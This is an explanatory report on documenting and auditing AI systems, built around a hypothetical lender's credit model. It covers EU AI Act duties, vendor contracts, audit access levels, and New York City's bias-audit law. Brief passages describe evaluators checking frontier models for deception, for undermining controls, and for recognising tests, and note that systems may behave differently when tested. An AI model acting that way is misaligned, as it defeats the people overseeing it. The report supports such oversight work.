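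Detailed official advice was slow to arrive, and FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, has called for clear and consistent guidance. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and supplies a questionnaire. It is written mainly for public authorities, but a lender can use it too.

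### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Engineers had their own forms of documentation before the Act. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets that record a data set's purpose, contents, method of collection, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Annex IV adopts the term for its description of training data. A datasheet can show that a data set contains few young borrowers, but not how a model trained on that data treats them.

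*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) introduced model cards, which report a model's performance for different groups. A lender's model card would leave out the software that converts salaries, the cut-off for approving loans, and the employee who reviews refusals. Any of these could lead the lender to refuse the wrong people even when the model is accurate.

System cards describe the wider system, including how several models and safeguards work together. AI developers commonly publish them with new general-purpose models. But a developer's card cannot contain the settings each customer chooses, so the lender would have to add its own cut-off and review procedure. None of the three documents records individual decisions, so they cannot replace logs.

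Voluntary cards also tend to omit the least flattering information. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) found that developers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Someone choosing a model needs the sections on limitations and evaluation far more than the one on training. The study covers one public site before the Act's high-risk duties applied, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

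More recently, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic comparison of what large developers disclose, gave them an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers also changed their criteria, so the drop is not an exact measure of decline. Both studies looked at what developers disclose to outsiders. A bank's confidential files may be better or worse, and outsiders can hardly check how complete they are.

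### What the vendor must tell the lender

The vendor owes the technical documentation to the authorities, while the lender is entitled to the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could reduce them
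- uses and foreseeable misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, what the system can supply to explain its output, and how to interpret that output
- when appropriate, its performance for specific groups
- when appropriate, what input data it needs, or other relevant information about the training and test data
- changes that the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment
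- human oversight measures
- the computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

Much of the information the lender needs most is required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", so a vendor could leave out figures for specific groups as not appropriate. However, point 3 of Annex IV calls for the vendor's own file to include the system's accuracy for specific groups, so the lender can ask for figures that the vendor should already have.

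A European standard, prEN 18229-2, still in draft in November 2026, will add some detail. *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes the standard as a set of terms, requirements and guidelines for building transparency into a system throughout its life. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the standard mainly addresses providers and is not specific to any sector. It should give vendors and lenders a common vocabulary, but it is unlikely to settle which error rates a credit vendor must report.

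For that reason, Schnurr (2025) recommends guidelines for each sector in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*. He suggests basing the instructions for use on model cards and adding risks, the circumstances that affect performance, and how the model fits into the wider system. Deployers would report problems to the provider, which would update the instructions for all its customers. This would help the lender, because another bank might be the first to notice that the model underrates hotel workers.

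Schnurr also argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the requirement that deployers can interpret its outputs. That may be enough for a machine that sorts parts in a factory, but a lender has to tell each refused applicant what counted against her, and the lender cannot learn this from the model's average accuracy. Several companies that might prefer the lighter duty, including Amazon and Microsoft, provided support or input for Schnurr's paper, though he alone is responsible for its views.

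### What US bank guidance now expects

US banks also buy many of their models, and their regulators have years of experience with the problem. The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other regulators on 17 April. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

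The new guidance is much less demanding than the old. According to the guidance, adequate documentation helps keep operations going, track recommendations and exceptions, and repair models, and an effective model inventory contains enough information to understand the models' risks. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI from it. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, but it can still face action if poor model management leads to unlawful or unsafe practices.

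The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank could therefore thoroughly document how a model might lose money but write very little about the creditworthy people it refuses. A lender that wants its documentation to also serve applicants needs a broader definition.

The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology for a model it buys, but still considers it sound practice to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to document any changes made for the bank. The withdrawn 2011 guidance is more useful to someone negotiating with a vendor because it listed what banks should obtain: evidence about the model's design and intended use, test results, known limits, and continued monitoring with results provided to clients. It also told banks to plan for the vendor no longer being available.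 A checklist for examiners at the FDIC, another US bank regulator, contained much the same items.

In a paper on bank models, Google, itself a vendor, proposes that documentation is sufficient if the bank can use and validate the model and understand its design, theory and logic. That test is reasonable as long as the bank decides whether the documentation passes it.

### Contract terms

The lender should write these expectations into its contract with the vendor before it buys. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement on information and technical access with the firms that supply its components. Here the provider is the vendor, so the requirement does not cover the vendor's contract with the lender.

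| Information | Why a vendor may hold it back | Term to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Results by group | The Act requires them only "when appropriate" | Figures for groups the lender names, with every version |
| Training data | Secrecy, or promises to data suppliers | Written sources, dates and known gaps; samples on site for the auditor |
| Features and reason codes | Rivals could copy the model | Exact definitions in confidence; a code never changes its meaning |
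| Faults found at other lenders | Embarrassment or liability | Notice within ten days, without naming the other lender |
| Coming changes | Notice delays releases | Sixty days' notice, a list of changes and a test version |
| Old versions | They cost money to run | Query access for as long as applicants can bring claims |
| Code and weights | Trade secrets | Inspection by the auditor; a copy held by a third party in case the vendor fails |

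A small lender may not get all of this. It can partly compensate by running its own tests on the model, varying one input at a time to see how the score changes and comparing the results with those of a simpler model. It should also record which terms the vendor refused, because those refusals explain some of the gaps in its matrix.

A lender becomes the provider if, for example, it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially. It then takes on all of a provider's duties, but it also has a stronger claim to the vendor's files than an ordinary deployer. Under the amended Article 25, the original vendor must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

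### The master record

The lender draws every other disclosure from a single set of internal documents, the master record. Staff should never retype a fact from this record into a letter or web page. They should refer to the numbered entry instead, so that when the entry changes, the lender can find every document that depends on it. Each entry needs an owner, a version number, a date and a list of events that require a revision.

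| Entry | Owner | Revise when | Documents that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and model version | Head of lending | The lender adds a use or receives a new version | Applicant notice, public page, impact assessment |
| Features and reason codes | Lead engineer | The vendor adds, drops or redefines a feature | Refusal letters, complaints guide, public feature list |
| Cut-offs | Credit risk manager | The cut-off moves | Refusal letters, public list of dates |
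| Results by group | Risk analyst | A month ends or a new version arrives | Auditor's file, yearly public figures |
| Known limits | Lead engineer | The vendor, a reviewer or a complaint reveals a fault | Staff guidance, public list without fraud loopholes |
| Affected groups and risks | Compliance officer | Any other entry changes who gets refused | Impact assessment |

Owners should be people with the authority to stop a release. A junior writer who owns the reason codes may spot an error in the letters but be unable to delay the new model until it is fixed. Everyone also has to use terms in the same sense. Otherwise, the vendor might use "accuracy" to mean the share of correct predictions while the lender uses it to mean something else. The ISO/IEC standard that helps the lender check its matrix for forgotten items can also supply shared terms, which the AI Standards Hub lists among the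 standard's aims.

New versions of an entry must not overwrite old ones. An applicant who objects in June to a refusal from March is entitled to an answer based on the model, cut-off and reasons used in March.

A single record prevents documents from contradicting each other, but any mistake in it spreads to all of them. If the entry for a feature is wrong, the letter, the complaints guide and the public page will all be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Someone therefore has to compare the record with the system itself.

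### When the vendor drops a feature

Suppose version 4.1 of the vendor's model uses how many times an applicant has applied for credit in the past six months. With each score, the model returns codes for the factors that counted most against the applicant, and the lender's software turns each code into a sentence, such as "You have applied for credit many times recently" for code 07.

The vendor then retrains the model on newer data. The number of recent applications no longer improves the predictions, so version 4.2 drops it. The vendor gives the unused code 07 to a new feature, the share of income that goes towards existing debts, but nobody tells the team that writes the lender's letters.

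An applicant with large debts now reads that she has applied for credit too often. She might wait six months and reapply, although paying off a credit card would have helped her far more. If code 07 appears in one refusal in five, the lender sends about 20 wrong letters a day, or 600 in a month.

The changes should have happened in this order:

1. The vendor updates the technical documentation, including the version, design, data, test results and history of changes, and then the instructions for use. It also decides whether it had planned the change in advance or made a substantial modification. The latter is a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. It requires a new assessment.
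2. The lender's lead engineer adds the new features and codes to the master record under version 4.2 and leaves the entries for 4.1 intact.
3. The risk analyst runs both versions on the same old applications.
4. The compliance officer revises the impact assessment if the results for any group have changed.
5. The letter writers, complaints desk and web team prepare new texts from the revised record.
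6. The lender switches the model, letters, complaints guide and public feature list on the same day.

The third step can reveal changes that don't show up in the overall approval rate. In a test on 10,000 old applications with the lender's usual mix, version 4.1 might approve 6,300 and version 4.2 6,320. But approvals in group A could have risen from 4,200 to 4,320 out of 6,000, while those in group B fell from 2,100 to 2,000 out of 4,000. The gap between the groups' approval rates would have grown from 17.5 to 22 percentage points, and the lender should find out why before switching to version 4.2.

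Switching versions needs care because some letters go out days after the decision. If the lender refused someone under version 4.1 on Monday and switched versions on Tuesday, Wednesday's letter must still use the version 4.1 meaning of code 07. The letter software should therefore look up the code under the version recorded in the log, not the version now running.

A simple check could have prevented the wrong letters by stopping the letter software whenever the model's version had no matching list of codes. But this works only if the vendor changes the version number every time it retrains the model, and a vendor might not do so for retraining it considers routine.

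The lender can also test the model without the vendor's help. Every night, it can have the model score a set of invented applicants twice, once with six recent credit applications each and once with none. Many of the scores differ under version 4.1, but every pair matches under version 4.2, so the lender cannot truthfully cite recent applications in its letters. Identical scores across hundreds of varied pairs are strong evidence that the model no longer uses the feature. A single pair would prove little, because a feature may affect only some applicants.

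Monthly counts of each reason give a slower warning. If code 07's share of refusals jumps from a fifth to a third, someone should ask why, although a change in the economy could also cause the jump.

A complaint may come first, perhaps from an applicant who has not applied for credit anywhere else in years. If the complaints desk only compares the letter with the code, it will find code 07 in both the log and its guide and reject her complaint. The desk also has to check the inputs. The log for version 4.2 contains no figure for recent applications, so they cannot have counted against her.

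Once the lender knows about the mistake, it can search the log for refusals with version 4.2 and code 07, send those 600 people the correct reason, and give them a new deadline for objecting. If the log did not record versions and codes, the lender could not tell which letters were wrong and would have to write to all 3,000 people it refused that month.

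## Giving auditors access and reporting what they find

The lender's engineers can check its master record against the system, but outsiders have little reason to believe a lender that reports favourably on its own work. An outside auditor can examine confidential evidence and publish a conclusion for people who will never see it. Their trust in that conclusion should depend on what the auditor could examine, who paid for the audit and who edited the report.

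### The steps of an audit

1. Criteria. The lender and the auditor write down what the system must achieve before either of them sees any results.
2. Scope. They list the products, software versions, dates and groups that the audit covers, and what it leaves out.
3. Independence and payment. The auditor discloses its ties to the lender and the vendor, and the fee does not depend on the outcome.
4. Access. The contract lists the systems, records and people available to the auditor, who notes every refusal.
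5. Testing. The auditor chooses the samples and the methods.
6. Findings. Each finding gives the criterion, the evidence and the uncertainty.
7. Response. The lender may correct factual errors but not conclusions. It states what it will fix and by when, or why it disagrees.
8. Reports. The auditor writes a full report for the lender's board and a shorter one for outsiders.

An audit's criteria have to be set before it begins, because the same data can support opposite verdicts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positives, the defendants it wrongly predicted would reoffend. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning a given score indicated the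 same risk in every group. Both sides had a defensible definition of fairness, and nobody had settled beforehand which one the software had to meet.

The lender could end up in the same argument. It approves 52.5% of applicants in group B and 70% in group A, so group B's rate is 75% of group A's. That fails the four-fifths rule, an American test with a threshold of 80%. But if 4% of approved borrowers in each group default, the lender can reply that it accepts equally safe borrowers from both. An auditor who chose the criterion after seeing these figures could decide whether the lender passed.

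The auditor also needs a say in the criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of audits for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. They want auditors to be able to define their own measures instead of just confirming the ones a company has picked.

Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor paid by the lender has a reason to soften its findings to keep the contract. An auditor can avoid this conflict by refusing payment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although AI companies have given it access and free tokens for using their models. An ordinary lender is unlikely to find an auditor who will examine its loan book for free.

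The lender can also choose a lenient auditor without breaking any rule. Suppose it asks three firms for a preliminary review and hires the one that found the fewest problems. The final report will look independent, and nobody outside will hear of the other two reviews. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. The lender could go further by having its board appoint the auditor for three years and by publicly explaining any decision to end the contract early.

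### What each kind of access can reveal

With black-box access, the auditor can submit applications and see the decisions, but not how the system reaches them. For example, the auditor might submit applications for two invented hotel workers who each earn €24,000 a year. One earns €2,000 every month, while the other earns €3,000 a month for half the year and €1,000 a month in the winter half. Both apply in winter with their last three payslips, and the system approves only the first. The auditor has found a fault that the published list of features would not reveal, because it shows only that the model uses income.

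A black-box auditor has to consider that the system may behave differently during a test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test, as an example of manipulated testing. A vendor's system could likewise identify test applicants by their lack of a real credit file and treat them more leniently.

Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as scores, logs, documentation and test methods. With scores and repayment records, the auditor can compare default rates among borrowers who scored just above the cut-off. Suppose that 160 of 2,000 such borrowers in group A defaulted (8%), but only 75 of 1,500 in group B (5%). The model rated all of them about equally risky, so it overstates group B's risk near the cut-off and has probably refused some people who would have repaid. A black-box auditor cannot discover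 this, because they test the model with invented applicants, who have no repayment records.

The gap can exist even though 4% of all approved borrowers in each group default, because that average includes people far above the cut-off. The gap is also unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. With only 100 borrowers in each group, though, 8 defaults against 5 could easily be chance. This is why Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system breaks a stated constraint.

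White-box access extends to the code, the model's parameters and the training data. The vendor's documentation might define default as three months without payment, while the code that labelled the training data counted a single missed payment as default. A seasonal worker who missed a payment in February and caught up in March would then be labelled a defaulter, and the model would learn to rate people like her as higher risks. A grey-box auditor would read the correct definition in the documentation and have no reason to question it.

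Access to internal documents and staff is separate from these three levels, and an auditor with full white-box access can still lack it. If a manager tells reviewers to clear sixty refusals an hour, that instruction won't appear in the code, but an auditor could find it in an email or hear about it from a reviewer. Auditors should interview staff without their manager present.

In the classification by Vadlamani and colleagues, an organisation's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have either white-box or grey-box access, and independent researchers and users have only black-box access. The lender doesn't fit this pattern because its vendor keeps the weights, so the lender's engineers have less access than an inspector at the vendor's premises would.

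Giving auditors more access also gives attackers more to steal from them. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels and uses codenames for unreleased models, which only the researchers directly involved may discuss. It also disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole an access key for public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

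The lender can reduce this risk by having the auditor work on the lender's machines and take away only totals. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those members must still be free to report their conclusions.

### The four assurance levels

An auditor could conclude "We found no discrimination" after an afternoon of reading or a year of tests. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

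| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the conclusion is worth | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly describes one system, and could be wrong if the company misled the auditor | Starting point for all frontier developers; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Also covers risks from how the company works | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
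| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions; all relevant systems, processes and risks | Stronger, but without the guarantee against deception at AAL-4 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | Rules out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The length of an audit also affects its conclusion, because a longer audit gives the auditor time to check statements against records and perhaps to watch the system change versions. But even a long audit's conclusion can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because models, the surrounding software and users' behaviour all change. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. At the lender, any finding that depended on a particular model version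 or cut-off should lapse when that version or cut-off changes.

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for frontier systems, which they define as those whose performance is at most a year behind the best, not for lenders. They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An unfair loan refusal fits none of these categories well, so the lender's auditor would have to take her criteria from lending and equality law.

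The advice to examine whole organisations applies to the lender too, because its refusals also depend on its cut-off and its reviewers. Distinguishing what an auditor checked from what she took on trust is as useful at a bank as at an AI company.

Some audit work that is too difficult at a frontier developer may be possible at a lender. An auditor could rerun all 100,000 applications from one year on an archived copy of the model, then compare the results with letters that applicants kept and with payments recorded at other banks. A lender that had altered its own logs would find it hard to alter those records too. The auditor still wouldn't learn about people whom branch staff had discouraged from applying, because they don't appear in any log.

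A lender should therefore describe its auditor's access in plain words instead of assigning itself an AAL number. Few customers would know what "AAL-2" means, and those who do might assume that the auditor also examined the vendor.

### What regulators can demand under the AI Act

The AI Act does not require an outside audit of the lender's credit model, even before the vendor sells it. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including credit models, carry out their own conformity assessment to establish whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Outside organizations called notified bodies assess some other systems, such as AI in certain medical devices. New York City, by contrast, requires published bias audits for some hiring software.

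Once a system is in use, the authorities can demand far more than a hired auditor can. The table shows the powers Söderlund describes alongside the position of the lender's auditor.

| Who is asking | Documentation and data | Source code | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | All documentation required by the Act, plus training, validation and test data | Yes, under the conditions below | Can test the system |
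| Notified body, where one is involved | Largely the same | No, but it can see relevant parameters | Can demand tests or run its own |
| Equality and data-protection bodies | Documentation that their work requires | No | Can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests |
| Auditor hired by the lender | Whatever the contracts allow | Whatever the contracts allow | Whatever the contracts allow |

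Under Article 74, the authority can request source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons, the code must be necessary to assess whether the system complies, and tests and audits based on the other information must have proved insufficient. The European Commission's original proposal would have let notified bodies see the code as well. Söderlund suspects that lawmakers removed this right because providers feared leaks. A provider may also choose any notified body in the EU, so even when certification is compulsory, it has some room to look for a lenient one.

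Article 78 requires the Act's enforcers to keep information confidential. An auditor working only for the lender is not enforcing the Act, so her duty of confidentiality has to come from her contract. The contract should state which facts she must keep secret and for how long. It should also let her answer a regulator's questions, because otherwise the lender could use confidentiality to hide an unlawful practice.

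Söderlund argues in the Act's favor that it largely avoids the old dispute over whether a particular algorithm is a trade secret, because the provider has to give the authorities the required information either way. EU trade-secret law already allows this disclosure, and the authorities can act on what they find, for example by taking a system off the market.

Söderlund is less confident that national authorities will have the means to use these powers. Many data-protection authorities have been short of money, and she cites two legal scholars who called the budget estimates for enforcing the AI Act "dangerously optimistic". More than 60% of EU companies that recruit IT specialists struggle to fill the posts, and public authorities compete for the same people. Enforcement could also differ between countries. A government that wanted to attract AI companies might keep its authority weak, and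 other scholars she cites point out that no EU body can revise a national authority's decision.

More outside checks before sale would help only partly. Söderlund notes that such a check covers a model's performance on particular data, and the same model can fail badly on other data or change later. For medical devices, notified bodies deal with this by returning at least once a year. The Commission can extend outside assessment to Annex III systems, but until it does, a lender that wants an independent check has to arrange one itself.

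If a model stays opaque despite full disclosure, an authority might have to rely on a second program that approximates it. Söderlund questions whether such tools are reliable enough for deciding whether a system is lawful. A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by buying a model simple enough for its auditor to understand.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two frontier developers began letting outside evaluators into their offices or agreed to do so. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while the company uses a model internally, others depend on the company's procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

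Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR on 15 October. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators would examine the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

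That is a change from earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of its own risks for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, but the reviewers' only source was Anthropic's internal risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower and depends on the assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

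| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | Anthropic gives employee-like access | OpenAI agrees access for each assessment and decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information |
| Delay | METR's statement on redaction mentions no right to delay | OpenAI may request a delay |
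| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| What evaluators may say about restrictions | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended on it | How restrictions affected their conclusions (Apollo Research and Transluce) |

The right to request a delay comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further terms that apply to Apollo Research. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The second term could prevent Apollo Research from publishing the most useful thing an employee says, although it may report that OpenAI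 declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of a September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since the main readers of its work are OpenAI's researchers. He cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that a company might buy has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with that company.

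Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a company can withhold a lot even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they must still trust METR's judgement.

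A redaction statement can also be reassuring. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI companies, METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two statements justify quite different levels of trust, though each is only a few lines long.

Even a company's honest summary of its own evidence can leave out useful information. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.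 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on confidential judgement about whether an AI system might escape human control. There is no settled way to measure this risk, so an evaluator cannot simply check a company against a standard. She argues that standards cannot develop if the evidence stays hidden. Her objection is weaker in lending, where anyone can agree on whether a borrower repaid. It still applies to the choice between definitions of fairness, and the auditor should explain that choice in public.

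The lender can adopt several of these terms without embedding an auditor for four months. OpenAI's assessors can appeal to its executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full findings. Transluce will also publish the access requests that OpenAI refused. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter, which is probably excessive for a lender that changes its model once a year. A yearly audit, with another after each major change, would suit the lender better.

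### The lender's two reports

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. The table shows how the lender's auditor might divide the results of a ten-week audit.

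| Part | Full confidential report | Summary that leaves the building |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Three tests with exact pass marks | The same tests in everyday language |
| Scope | Consumer loans, version 4.1, one year's applications; mortgages excluded | The same |
| Independence | Fixed fee and every tie to the lender or vendor | The same |
| Access | Scores, logs, repayment records, two days with the vendor's code, 14 named interviews; vendor refused the raw training data | The same, without names |
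| Test 1: equal risk at the cut-off | Failed. 8% of group A and 5% of group B defaulted just above it; exact scores and counts | Failed. The two percentages, with the number of borrowers and the margin of error |
| Cause | Software multiplies three months' pay by four; relevant lines of code | Software misjudges incomes that vary during the year |
| Test 2: truthful reasons | Failed. 12 of 400 sampled letters gave a reason absent from the log; case numbers | Failed. 3% of sampled letters gave a wrong reason |
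| Test 3: real human review | Failed. Reviewers opened 120 of 400 sampled files; results for each team | Failed. Staff opened 30% of sampled files |
| Security | A type of forged payslip that the software accepts | One fraud weakness, withheld until fixed |
| Response | Tasks, budgets and responsible managers | Each fix and its deadline, and any finding the lender disputes |

The summary is shorter but still includes all three failures. It leaves out the lender's exact pay calculation because applicants could exploit it. A hotel worker who earns €3,000 a month in summer could apply in September and appear to earn €36,000 a year instead of €24,000. Once the lender has switched to twelve months of payslips, applicants can no longer exploit the old formula, so the lender can publish it.

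Seasonal workers shouldn't have to wait for the new software. The summary should tell anyone with an uneven income how to ask for a review, and the lender should search its logs for people it has already refused because of the error.

The lender should comment on a draft before the auditor finishes either report. If the lender points out that 20 of the 400 sampled files were duplicates, the auditor should correct the count. If the lender only objects that "failed" sounds harsh, that objection should go in the lender's response. The auditor should keep both drafts so that a regulator can see what changed.

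The auditor should then return to check the repairs. She can resubmit the two invented hotel workers on the day the new software starts, but she cannot repeat the test at the cut-off until new borrowers have had time to repay or default. Until then, the lender can say it has fixed the calculation, but not that it has removed the gap between the groups.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

If the lender controlled the summary, it could write, "An independent audit found that approved borrowers in both groups repay equally often." This is true, because 4% of approved borrowers in each group default overall, but it leaves out the finding at the cut-off, which suggests that the lender is refusing reliable borrowers. The auditor should therefore write the summary, or at least have the right to publish a correction.

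A narrow scope can have the same effect before the audit begins. If the contract covers only "the model", the auditor may test it with correct yearly incomes and find that it handles them well. The faulty lending system then passes because the error is in the software that converts the payslips. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: drawing a conclusion about the whole system from one isolated part. The scope should cover every step from the application form to the decision letter.

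Redaction is harder to judge because each deletion may have a good reason. The percentages might seem commercially sensitive, and the cause a vendor's secret. If both were removed, readers would learn only that the auditor "made recommendations about income processing". The auditor can test a redacted version by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the full report and asking whether the lender passed. If that person gets the answer wrong, the redaction has removed the finding, and the auditor should reword the summary to convey it without revealing the secret.

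Readers are most likely to misread a conclusion when it omits what access the auditor had. An auditor who examined 100 borrowers in each group could honestly write "We found no evidence of unequal treatment," even though 3,500 borrowers were enough to reveal the problem. The summary should state the sample size, and any access that the lender or vendor refused, in the same paragraph as the conclusion, because journalists will quote that paragraph and many readers will see nothing else.

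## Publishing audit summaries and public registers

Once the lender's auditor finishes the summary, the lender has to publish it where outsiders can find it. Journalists, researchers and campaigners usually want to compare organisations, so they need figures that every organisation calculates the same way. They also need to know why a page is missing, because an organisation that publishes nothing may have nothing to report or may be withholding results. New York City requires employers to publish figures about their hiring software, and the UK, Australia and the EU have set up public registers.

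### What employers in New York City must publish

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

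The employer must make sure the audit happens, according to the city's FAQ, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The vendor that built the tool has no such duty, but it may commission an audit and share it with customers. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a shared audit only if it gave the auditor its own records.

The law applies to jobs based at least partly in a city office and to remote jobs attached to one. It covers every stage of screening, but only for people who have applied for a specific job. An employer can therefore use unaudited software to decide whom to invite to apply.

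DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the employer must post on the jobs section of its website:

- the date of the latest audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- where the audit's data came from
- for each group, the number of applicants, the rate at which the tool selected them or scored them highly, and the impact ratio
- the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know

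The employer must keep this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

Under Local Law 144, an employer whose audit shows very poor results can post them and keep using the tool. Discrimination law still applies, but other agencies enforce it. The audit rule therefore depends on someone reading the figures and acting on them.

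### How to calculate the impact ratio

For each group, the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied to get a selection rate, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These rows come from DCWP's rule, which gives an invented example of a tool that screens CVs.

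| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

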